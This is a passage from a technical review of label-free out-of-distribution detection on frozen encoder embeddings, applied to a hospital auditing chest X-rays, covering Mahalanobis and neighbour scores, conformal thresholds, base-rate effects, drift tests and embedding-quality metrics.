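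With SimCLR, the Mahalanobis score got worse as the number of clusters grew. This may be partly because Sinhamahapatra and colleagues estimated a separate covariance for each cluster. With ten clusters, they had to estimate some 2.1 million variances and covariances per cluster from about 5,000 images. A shared covariance avoids this problem but assumes that all clusters have the same shape. In one of their encoders, the largest cluster had almost 2.5 times the radius of the smallest. Even so, giving each cluster its own cut-off usually did slightly worse than using a common one, though they concluded that there was "no clear winner".

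Clustering can also compress the reference set. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, tested this on CLINC150, a collection of text requests to a virtual assistant. They replaced about 15,000 reference embeddings with 2,000 k-means centres and scored each new request by its distance to them. The AUROC was 0.979, the same as with nearest neighbours, and scoring the test set took 0.7 seconds instead of 7. Their own method approximates each embedding as a weighted combination of several centres and uses the approximation error as the score, which gave an AUROC of 0.982.

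These detectors ran without labels, but Gulati and colleagues had fine-tuned the encoder with labels for the familiar categories. On newsgroup posts, with half of the categories treated as unfamiliar, nearest neighbours and k-means both had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 with the fine-tuned encoder and only 0.69 without fine-tuning. Soft clustering dropped less, from 0.81 to 0.72.

Some of the remaining errors are hard to blame on the detector. In one test, the familiar categories included a newsgroup for items for sale, while the medical and electronics newsgroups were unfamiliar. Someone had advertised amplifier boards for medical sensors in the medical newsgroup. The post was labeled unfamiliar, but its content was an ordinary advertisement and it scored like one. A hospital would see the same effect if it defined "unfamiliar" by ward and scanned a patient with an ordinary chest in a new ward.

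### Does the choice of detector matter with a good encoder?

Barkley and colleagues tested whether large frozen encoders make elaborate detectors unnecessary. They covered 59 combinations of an encoder and a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They compared the global Mahalanobis score with ReSCOPED, which uses the density of the reference data around each new embedding.

ReSCOPED's diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from the reference embeddings. At any point *z*, this network provides an estimate of *s*(*z*), the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the density rises. It also provides an estimate of the curvature *κ*(*z*), which measures how quickly *s* changes around that point. The detector computes

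*T*(*z*) = ‖*s*(*z*)‖² / *κ*(*z*)

and flags the input if such a value of *T* is rare in the reference data.

For a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, *s*(*z*) is −*z* and *κ* is 768, so *T* is the squared length of *z* divided by 768. Almost all points drawn from this distribution have a squared length close to 768, which gives a *T* close to 1. At the centre, *T* is 0. ReSCOPED would flag an input there because hardly any points fall near the centre, even though the density is highest there. The Mahalanobis score would rate the same input as perfectly typical, because only large values count as suspicious.

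*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) also learns what is normal before looking for departures from it. It describes each input by four neighbourhood statistics, such as whether the input lies within the usual neighbour distance of any reference point. It learns the normal range of these statistics by treating part of the familiar data as if it were new. Some of the statistics use distances among the new inputs, so an input's score can depend on which other inputs are scored with it.

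The table gives AUROC for the two detectors that Barkley and colleagues compared. DINOv3 is a family of image encoders trained without labels, and Qwen3 is a family of language models. In the image task, the familiar data are photographs from 200 ImageNet categories and the unfamiliar data are similar photographs of other things. In the SST task, the familiar data are sentences from film reviews and the unfamiliar data come from other kinds of text.

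| Task | Encoder | Global Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3 small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3 base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3 large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| SST | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| SST | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| SST | Qwen3 4B | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| CLINC150 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CLINC150 | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 |
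| CLINC150 | Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 as the encoder grows, though which detector scores higher changes at each step. On SST, the gap shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002. With BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED scores higher on CLINC150 (0.815 against 0.791) and much lower on SST (0.802 against 0.965). Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters little with a strong encoder.

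The pattern is clear in these results, but they cover only three sizes each of two encoder families. On CLINC150 there was no gap to close. A larger encoder also did not always improve detection. With small photographs of ten kinds of object as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the global score's AUROC fell slightly as DINOv3 grew, from 0.997 to 0.983. BERT's global score on SST was higher than any Qwen3 model's.

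Barkley and colleagues also say that frozen encoders now rival or outperform encoders fine-tuned with labels. Their fine-tuned text baselines all use BERT, and the best reaches 0.821 on CLINC150. The much smaller encoder that Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned reached about 0.98 on CLINC150, against 0.90 for the largest frozen Qwen3 model. The studies may have set up the task differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labels can still help considerably.

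For a hospital with a frozen encoder, these results favour starting with the global Mahalanobis score, which needs no training and has almost no settings. ReSCOPED does need training, but only about two minutes on one graphics processor, and it adds roughly 5 milliseconds per input.

### Why Mahalanobis detection varies between encoders

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) are less optimistic about Mahalanobis scores in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They tested class-conditional scores on more than 20 image encoders, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the familiar data and five other datasets as the unfamiliar data. The average FPR95 ranged from 25% for a large vision transformer to 57% for a version of EVA02, another transformer. The encoders' classification accuracy did not predict these differences well.

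The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the global score from the class-conditional one, changed the ranking of the encoders. It lowered the worst encoder's FPR95 from 57% to 37% but raised DINOv2's from 34% to 41%. Nearest neighbours had a lower FPR95 than the ordinary class-conditional Mahalanobis score on some encoders, such as one version of BEiTv2 (35% against 44%), and a higher one on others, such as DINOv2 (40% against 34%).

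To explain the variation, Janiak and colleagues measured two properties of the familiar embeddings. One is the local intrinsic dimension, *m*, the number of directions in which the data vary within a small neighbourhood. It reflects how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. If *r*ⱼ is the distance to the *j*-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

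*m* = −1 / (average of log(*r*ⱼ/*r*ₖ) over the *k* nearest neighbours)

They used *k* = 50 and averaged over the dataset.

The other property is how unevenly within-class variance is spread across directions. Janiak and colleagues measured this by sorting the variances from largest to smallest, plotting their logarithms against their rank, and taking the slope, *s*, of the best-fitting line. A steep slope means some directions have far less variance than others. Because the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, small deviations in those directions can dominate the score. For one encoder, the lowest-variance directions contributed most of the ability to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

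Across encoders, detection tended to be better when the product *m*|*s*| was low. An auditor without labels can compute *m* but not *s*, which depends on the classes. Clusters could be used in place of classes, but that would need to be tested separately. The global score, which needs no labels, was related mainly to the overall covariance and the spread of the class means.

The explanation for the correlation is less certain than the correlation itself. Janiak and colleagues also used the product to choose a rescaling for each encoder, and their rule usually picks the one with the highest product, not the lowest. They point out that a comparison between encoders need not identify the best setting within one encoder. Still, this result means an auditor cannot simply adjust the embeddings to make the product small.

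### Short vectors and normalisation

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the variation between encoders to the lengths of the embedding vectors. SwinV2-B classified ImageNet photographs with 87.1% accuracy, but its FPR95 with the class-conditional score was 58% on NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside the ImageNet categories. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31%.

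The class-conditional score assumes that the vectors in each class are normally distributed, with the same covariance for every class. If this were true, the vectors of a class would have nearly equal lengths in high dimensions. The lengths of SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, and inputs with short vectors got low unfamiliarity scores whether they were familiar or not. Plain black or other single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector often accepted them as familiar.

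For example, suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and equal spread in both directions. A familiar image at (20, 0) points the same way as the mean but has a longer vector, and it lies 10 units from the mean. An unfamiliar image at (3, 3) points in a different direction but is only 7.6 units away, so it looks more typical. Scaling every vector to unit length puts the mean and the familiar image at (1, 0) and the unfamiliar image at (0.71, 0.71), about 0.77 units away. The drawback is that scaling also moves an image at (100, 0) to (1, 0).

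Müller and Hein scaled the embeddings of 44 ImageNet models to unit length before computing the means and covariance, and reported that this consistently improved detection. They also measured how much the variances of individual classes differed from the shared ones. Scaling reduced this measure from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 for the transformer that already detected unfamiliar inputs well.

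Janiak and colleagues varied how strongly vectors are normalized by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power *β*. Setting *β* = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and *β* = 1 gives it unit length. With *β* = 0.5, a vector of length 4 gets a length of 2. Averaged over 21 encoders, scaling to unit length lowered FPR95 from 40.4% to 37.6%. Choosing *β* separately for each encoder from the familiar data lowered the average only slightly further, to 37.2%.

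### Where the studies agree and conflict

All three studies found large differences between encoders. Barkley and colleagues found that moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raised the global score's AUROC on ImageNet-200 by 0.18, about twice the largest gap between detectors on that task. Janiak and colleagues found that FPR95 differed by more than 30 percentage points between encoders, while the averages for the Mahalanobis variants were within about 3 points of each other.

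The studies conflict on whether a larger encoder makes the choice of detector unimportant. Larger encoders generally did better within a family in Janiak and colleagues' tests too, but size alone is a poor guide when the families differ. The large vision transformer had an FPR95 of 25%, compared with 36% for its base version. The large EVA02, at 37%, did no better than that base transformer, and switching to the relative distance still lowered its FPR95 by 4 points.

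Differences in study design explain part of this conflict. Barkley and colleagues used no class labels, left the encoders unchanged and measured AUROC. Janiak and colleagues used class means, tested mostly encoders fine-tuned with labels, and measured FPR95, which can differ between detectors with almost the same AUROC. For a hospital without labels, Barkley and colleagues' results are more direct evidence, but they don't cover medical images.

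Scaling embeddings to unit length helped 17 of the 21 encoders in Janiak and colleagues' table and hurt four. These results partly agree with Müller and Hein, because two of the four used the same training recipe as the transformer they had singled out as already having well-behaved lengths. A third was DINOv2, whose average FPR95 rose only from 33.8% to 34.5%. Since RAD-DINO's developers used the DINOv2 method, our hospital has no strong reason to expect scaling to help. It can compare the lengths of its reference embeddings and, if they vary widely, run the detector with and without scaling.

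### Inputs designed to look familiar

An attacker may design an unfamiliar input to avoid detection. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, studied recommender systems into which an attacker inserts fake user profiles to promote certain products. Their main encoder, LightGCN, learned an embedding for each profile without labels showing which were fake. They then computed several label-free scores, including each embedding's mean distance to its ten nearest neighbours and its distance from the centre of all the embeddings.

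The AUROC depended heavily on the kind of attack. In a set of film ratings, the neighbour distance detected profiles filled with random items with an AUROC of 0.93. Its AUROC was 0.000 for profiles filled with popular items, so the fake profiles all looked more normal than the genuine ones. In a set of ratings for musical instruments, none of the four scores had an AUROC above 0.21 on any of the three kinds of attack. Reversing the scores would have produced good detectors, but without labels nobody could know which ones to reverse.

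Fakes made by the same method probably resemble one another and form a dense clump, so each fake's nearest neighbours are other fakes. The effect of *k* fits this explanation. For fakes made by a generative network, the AUROC of the neighbour distance was 0.000 for every *k* up to 100 but 0.96 at *k* = 400. Once *k* exceeds the number of fakes in the clump, a fake's neighbours must include genuine profiles farther away. When different kinds of attack occurred together, their opposite errors partly cancelled out, as in the example with scans at 0 and 30. The distance from the centre had AUROCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.22 for three attacks separately and 0.67 for the mixture.

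Two standard anomaly detectors did no better on another set of film ratings. Isolation forest flagged 15.5% of all profiles, and local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, flagged 12.7%. Neither flagged any of the 273 fake profiles, whereas picking the same number of profiles at random would have caught about 42 and 35 of them, respectively. Clustering found a stable division of the same profiles, with a silhouette of 0.41, but it was almost unrelated to the fraud.

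These failures don't directly apply to a hospital with a clean reference set, because the fakes were already in the data when the encoder learned its embeddings, and a label-free check could not remove them from the comparison. A hospital faces a similar situation if it searches last year's archive for fabricated scans using the archive itself as the reference set.

The hardest attack to detect copied a real user's entire history and added one to three products. On the first set of film ratings, the best label-free score using embeddings had an AUROC of 0.60, and even detectors trained with labels stayed near 0.5. LightGCN uses only which items a user rated, so a copied list looks almost the same as the original. Swarup and colleagues prove that if fake and genuine profiles have the same distribution in the information the encoder uses, no detector that uses only the embeddings can do better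 than chance.

Swarup and colleagues searched the raw data for fake profiles by computing the highest Jaccard overlap between each profile's list of items and any other profile's. This simple check had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 for the copying attack on all three datasets, though it also flagged many of the genuine users whose histories the attacker had copied. It did worse than chance on the mixtures of simpler attacks, where the fakes were not copies of anyone. A hospital looking for duplicated or fabricated scans should therefore compare the image files as well as the embeddings, and examine unusually small neighbour distances as well as large ones.

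## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

An unfamiliarity score only ranks scans, so the hospital still has to choose a score above which it raises an alarm. It can set this threshold using only the scores of familiar scans, but it needs scans known to be unfamiliar to test whether the alarm catches them.

### A threshold from familiar scans alone

The hospital first splits its familiar scans into a reference set and a calibration set, keeping each patient's scans in the same set. The reference set supplies the mean and covariance or the neighbours. The calibration set shows how the detector scores familiar scans that were not used to fit it. A detector tends to give low scores to the scans used to fit it, so a threshold based on the reference scans would flag too many new familiar scans.

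Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert a new scan's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of *n* calibration scans:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (*n* + 1)

If *n* = 999 and four calibration scores are at least as large as the new scan's score, then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. A hospital that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 would flag this scan. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so with fewer than 19 calibration scans the alarm could never go off.

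The rule flags at most 5% of familiar scans on average. If the new scan is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only the top 50 places trigger an alarm. The 5% limit holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as the new scan and the calibration scans are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Scans drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

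### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. Bates and colleagues give a formula for how much the actual rate varies between sets. For 95% of calibration sets, it lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% with 999 scans, and between about 1.7% and 10% with 99. They also give a way to adjust the p-values so that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration scans, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector will miss somewhat more unfamiliar scans.

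The guarantee also no longer holds when familiar scans change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets a robot's alarm threshold using only successful runs, and warns that worn hardware or drifting sensors can make the guaranteed false-alarm rate wrong. A change in the mix of patients can matter too, because a single threshold may produce different false-alarm rates for different classes (*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). Suppose the alarm flags 3% of ordinary scans and 15% of intensive-care scans. The overall rate is 5% if one scan in six comes from intensive care, but 9% if half of them do.

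Running several detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets a separate 5% threshold for each of three detectors and accepts an input only if all three accept it. The 5% guarantee applies to each detector separately, so together the three could flag up to 15% of familiar inputs.

Setting the threshold to flag 5% of familiar scans does not guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar ones. A detector that gave every scan a random score would also flag 5% of familiar scans, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar ones, and no other threshold would help it tell the two apart. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs cannot be guaranteed for all possible distributions, so any guarantee about detection must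 assume something about the unfamiliar inputs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 scans, of which 100 (1%) are unfamiliar. The detector catches 80 of these. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar scans, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms (about 14%) are correct.

In general, if *π* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar,

share of alarms that are right = *π* × catch rate / (*π* × catch rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate)

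If 10% of the scans were unfamiliar, the same detector's alarms would be right 64% of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar scans, they would be right 94% of the time, but the hospital could learn little from that figure about how often alarms would be right in daily use.

Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. For half of our hospital's alarms to be right, the detector could flag only 80 familiar scans, or 0.8%, while still catching 80 unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would usually catch fewer unfamiliar scans too.

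Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in financial data. Their detector treated sudden price movements as signs of economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. On dates when the US Federal Reserve always made an announcement, every detection was necessarily correct. On the first Friday of each month, when 82% of dates had an announcement, 91% of detections were correct. On a broader range of dates, about 10% of which had an announcement, only 18.3% of detections were correct, although the average of the first two results would have suggested 95.5%.

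The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that had 9.4 times its false-alarm rate. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be right, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

A hospital that scores scans in bulk can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of flagged scans that are false alarms at or below a chosen level *q*. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* × *q*/*m*, and flags the scans with the *k* smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values are not independent, because an unlucky calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues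 prove that the procedure still limits the expected share of false alarms, again on average over calibration sets.

The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 999 calibration scans, 10,000 new ones and *q* = 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags scans with this value only if there are at least 100 of them. If 80 unfamiliar scans had this value, only about ten familiar scans would have it too, for a total of about 90, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration scans, ten scans at the smallest possible p-value would be enough.

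### Testing whole batches for gradual drift

Some changes affect the mix of scans without making any single scan unusual. Suppose portable machines produce 20% of the hospital's scans, and a new ward raises this to 60%. The reference set already contains many portable scans, so the new ones may not score highly, even though this month's scans as a whole differ from last year's. To detect this, the hospital can compare a batch of new embeddings with a batch from the reference set.

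The auditor can test each coordinate separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two batches in the share of scans below any given value. With 768 coordinates, the auditor would usually divide the 5% significance level by 768 (the Bonferroni correction) to limit false alarms. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the coordinates together and compares the similarity of scans within each batch with the similarity of scans from different batches. The auditor can also train a classifier to tell the batches apart and check whether it beats guessing on held-out scans. This needs no diagnoses, since the labels are "old" and "new".

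For MMD, we can calculate the p-value by shuffling, as in the earlier test of clusters against metadata. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference and 200 new chest X-rays, randomly split them into two groups 999 times, and counted how often the groups differed as much as the real batches.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested all three approaches on a collection of 130,486 retinal images. They simulated changes in the mix of patients and in image quality that left each new image similar to some of the old ones. The classifier worked best overall. After training on 1,000 images from each batch, it needed 100 further images from each to detect a shift towards patients with additional diseases every time, and 500 to detect a shift in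 image quality every time. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected a shift in patients' sex only 79% of the time.

Batch tests are a poor choice when only a few inputs are odd, because the others dilute the difference. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in batches of small images. With 100 images, their best coordinate-by-coordinate method detected the change in 25%, 53% and 64% of cases. With 1,000 images, it detected 54%, 72% and 84%. They suggest that scoring individual inputs may suit the 10% case better. A hospital that wants to catch both a few corrupted scans and a slow change in its patients should therefore score each scan and also run batch tests.

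Combining the individual p-values into a batch test is risky because Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm about 20% of the time. They provide a correction, and the shuffling test avoids the problem.

Repeating a test also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily, should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even if nothing changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated months without change using a table of census data. The population stability index, which compares histograms, gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. MMD with default settings gave hardly any false alarms, but it missed almost every change when Singh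 shifted only people's ages.

A real change in the embeddings may have no effect on the hospital's diagnostic model. Badea and colleagues altered embeddings in directions that the classifier's final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. Their embedding test still raised an alarm in all six experiments. After an alarm, the hospital should therefore check a labelled sample before concluding that the model has got worse.

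### Building near, middle and far test sets

To estimate how many unfamiliar scans the detector would catch, the hospital needs examples at several distances from the reference set. It could use the following:

| Test set | Example | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Adult chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, a condition left out of the reference set | The diagnosis |
| Middle | Children's chest X-rays, with only adults in the reference set | The patient's age |
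| Far | X-rays of knees and hands | The body part |

Measuring the catch rate requires ground-truth labels, even if the detector and its threshold don't. The near set takes the most work because someone also has to check the reference and calibration sets for collapsed lungs. If the reference set contains some, the condition is already in-distribution.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that researchers define near and far inconsistently, and that in practice "near" often just means hard to detect. The hospital should choose its near and far sets by what the scans show, not by how the detector scores them. Because of this problem, Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, retracted an earlier finding that label-free detectors fall further behind supervised ones as unfamiliar inputs get nearer. The original correlation was −0.79, but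 nearness had been measured by a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

The artefacts in the test sets should also vary in appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tests 40 detectors and finds that changing an artefact's colour affects how well they detect it, particularly if they use embeddings. Results from a test set with one type of pacemaker might therefore be misleading for another type.

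Some test images labelled unfamiliar may actually be familiar. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found the same photograph in both the familiar and unfamiliar parts of an older benchmark. The hospital can check for such errors by viewing each unfamiliar scan beside its nearest reference scans. It should remove duplicates and mislabelled scans but keep those that are just hard to detect, because removing them would inflate the result.

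The hospital should not use the test scans to choose the detector's settings, and it should report the results for each set separately. It should also account for the uncertainty from small samples. If the detector catches 80 of 100 near scans, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%.

### When a good AUROC hides a useless threshold

Suppose 90 of 100 familiar scans have low scores and the other ten, perhaps of patients lying in unusual positions, have very high ones. All the unfamiliar scans score in between. A random unfamiliar scan outscores a random familiar one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But to accept 95 familiar scans, the threshold has to be above five of the ten high scores, and therefore above every unfamiliar scan's score. The detector then accepts every unfamiliar scan, so the FPR95 is 100%.

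Real detectors can come close to this. In De la Jara and colleagues' tests, a Mahalanobis detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.82 on photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, but its FPR95 was 87%, only a little better than the roughly 95% that *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gives for an uninformative detector.

In the example, the hospital could add more patients in unusual positions to the reference set, or accept a higher false-alarm rate. At a threshold that flags 10% of familiar scans, the detector would catch every unfamiliar one. The AUROC still suggests that a better threshold may exist, but the hospital should also report the catch rate at the threshold it plans to use.

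### A detector that did worse than chance

Balachandran tested a detector that measured how switching off parts of the encoder changed a document's embedding. When the detector had to recognise memos as unfamiliar among scanned business documents, its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet a linear classifier trained with labels on the same measurements separated memos from the other documents perfectly.

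The benchmark was at fault, because memos were in both the encoder's training data and the detector's reference set, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from both, retrained the encoder and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. With ordinary embeddings, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis detector and from 0.634 to 0.924 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

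Balachandran turned this pattern into a check for leaked classes. It flags a benchmark if a supervised linear classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors stays below 0.65. In tests on four image classifiers, it flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked benchmarks, and both misses involved the cat class. It passed 31 of 32 clean benchmarks.

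Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. The only pair it flagged was a false alarm, since that pair is hard to separate but has no leak. These benchmarks therefore appear free of this fault, though they may have others, such as duplicated images.

The evidence for the check is weaker than its success rates suggest. The 52 test cases came from only four classifiers, and Balachandran gives a 95% interval of 70% to 97% for the share of leaks it catches. On the documents that prompted the study, the check flagged the leak in only two of five training runs when it used ordinary embeddings.

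A more reliable test is to remove the suspect class from the reference set and score that class again, without retraining the encoder. For the 20 leaked image benchmarks, the better detector's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class in the reference set and from 0.81 to 1.00 without it. A hospital could do the same if its detector performed badly on collapsed lungs. If removing the suspected cases made little difference, the cause might instead be the geometry of the embeddings, as with the scan that lay between two familiar groups.

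### Why detector rankings do not transfer

The detector that wins on a public benchmark may do poorly with a hospital's own model and data, so choosing it doesn't replace this testing. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets, using three models that embed both images and text. Most of these detectors compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of the familiar categories' names. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one dataset. Changing only the model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

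They attribute many of the reversals to two properties of the similarities between an image and the category names. The level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is how far the level exceeds the average similarity. Suppose one photograph has similarities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 to three bird species, and another has 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. Their levels differ, but both have a sharpness of 0.10. The MaxLogit detector gives them different scores because it uses the level, while the MCM detector gives them the same score because it depends only on the differences between similarities.

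Which property matters depends on the data. On bird photographs, the level separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, and MaxLogit had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On the 1,000 ImageNet categories, sharpness was more useful, and MCM had an FPR95 of 60%, compared with 73% for MaxLogit.

The Mahalanobis detector, the closest of the seven to what our hospital would use, varied even more. Its FPR95 was 0.2% on handwritten digits, 18% on small photographs of ten kinds of object and 97% on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that it works well when familiar images form compact groups and poorly when those images are very diverse. They did not test medical images, so our hospital cannot tell from these results how well the detector would work on chest X-rays.

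To address this, they convert a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 familiar images, and judge each new image by its least familiar percentile. They then set the threshold on another 1,000 familiar images. On average, this lowered the FPR95 from 43% to 31% for MCM and from 40% to 22% for Mahalanobis. It also made the choice of detector matter much less. For five detectors that use only images and category names, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank from 30 percentage points to 3.

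The method improved 61 of 65 combinations of detector and dataset. In the other four, a noisy measurement outweighed a detector that was already working well. Mahalanobis still had an FPR95 of 57% on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. RAD-DINO's embeddings have no category names to compare with, so our hospital could not use this version directly. It could combine percentiles from other scores, such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, but it would have to test the combination on its own near, middle and far sets.

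## Whether label-free scores predict a model's accuracy

A hospital choosing between several frozen encoders wants to know which will support the most accurate diagnoses. Once its model is in use, it also wants to know how accurate the model is on this month's scans. It could measure both with labelled scans, but labelling takes up radiologists' time. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that summarise the geometry of a whole set of embeddings in one number, which they hope tracks accuracy.

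### Four scores for a whole set of embeddings

**RankMe.** The embeddings of a set of scans form a matrix with one row per scan. The matrix's singular values, *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, measure how far the embeddings extend in each of their main directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get its share *p*ₖ, and compute

RankMe = exp(−sum of *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

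RankMe is roughly the number of directions the embeddings use. With four equal singular values, each share is 0.25 and RankMe is 4. If the values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the embeddings have nearly collapsed onto a line, and RankMe is 1.18. The ordinary rank of the matrix is 4 in both cases, because it counts every singular value above zero.

A linear probe can only use directions present in its input, so collapsed embeddings limit how many classes it can separate. Some tasks therefore need a high rank, but a high rank does not guarantee accuracy on any task. The benefit also levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes, so this argument has little bearing on a probe for a single diagnosis. Whitening raises RankMe to its maximum for any encoder whose embeddings vary in every direction, even though it adds no information.

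Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 encoders trained with five self-supervised methods. When they used it to choose training settings, ImageNet accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of what they got by choosing with labels. They recommend it only for comparing runs of the same training method.

**The spectral decay exponent.** *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) describes how quickly the variance *λ*ⱼ falls from one principal direction to the next:

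*λ*ⱼ ∝ *j*^(−*α*)

With *α* = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with *α* = 2 it has a hundredth. To estimate *α*, the auditor plots the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of *j*, fits a straight line and reverses the sign of its slope. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) describes a value of 1 as attractive because it gives the best generalisation in a theoretical analysis of linear regression.

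**Self-Cluster.** Tsitsulin and colleagues also proposed a score for how far the embeddings are from pointing evenly in all directions. If *m* is the average squared cosine similarity between two different inputs and *d* is the number of coordinates, their score simplifies to

Self-Cluster = (*m* − 1/*d*) / (1 − 1/*d*)

(The printed formula omits a square that its stated range requires.) The score is about 0 when the vectors' directions are evenly spread and 1 when all the vectors lie on one line through the origin. Despite the score's name, a high value need not mean the embeddings form separate groups. The speech encoder mentioned earlier, whose embeddings of random recordings had similarities of 0.92 to 0.98, would score roughly 0.9 simply because its embeddings share a large common component.

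**Intrinsic dimension.** Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the data lie. For each point, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, giving a ratio *μ*. In *d* dimensions, volume grows as distance to the power *d*. If the points are evenly dense around a given point, the volume out to its nearest neighbour and the extra volume out to the second follow the same distribution, and the density cancels out of their ratio. It follows that

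share of points with *μ* above *x* = *x*^(−*d*)

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a flat surface, a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand do. If *μ* is the ratio of the second distance to the first, a simple estimate of the dimension *d* is 1 divided by the average of log *μ*, so an average of 0.05 gives 20.

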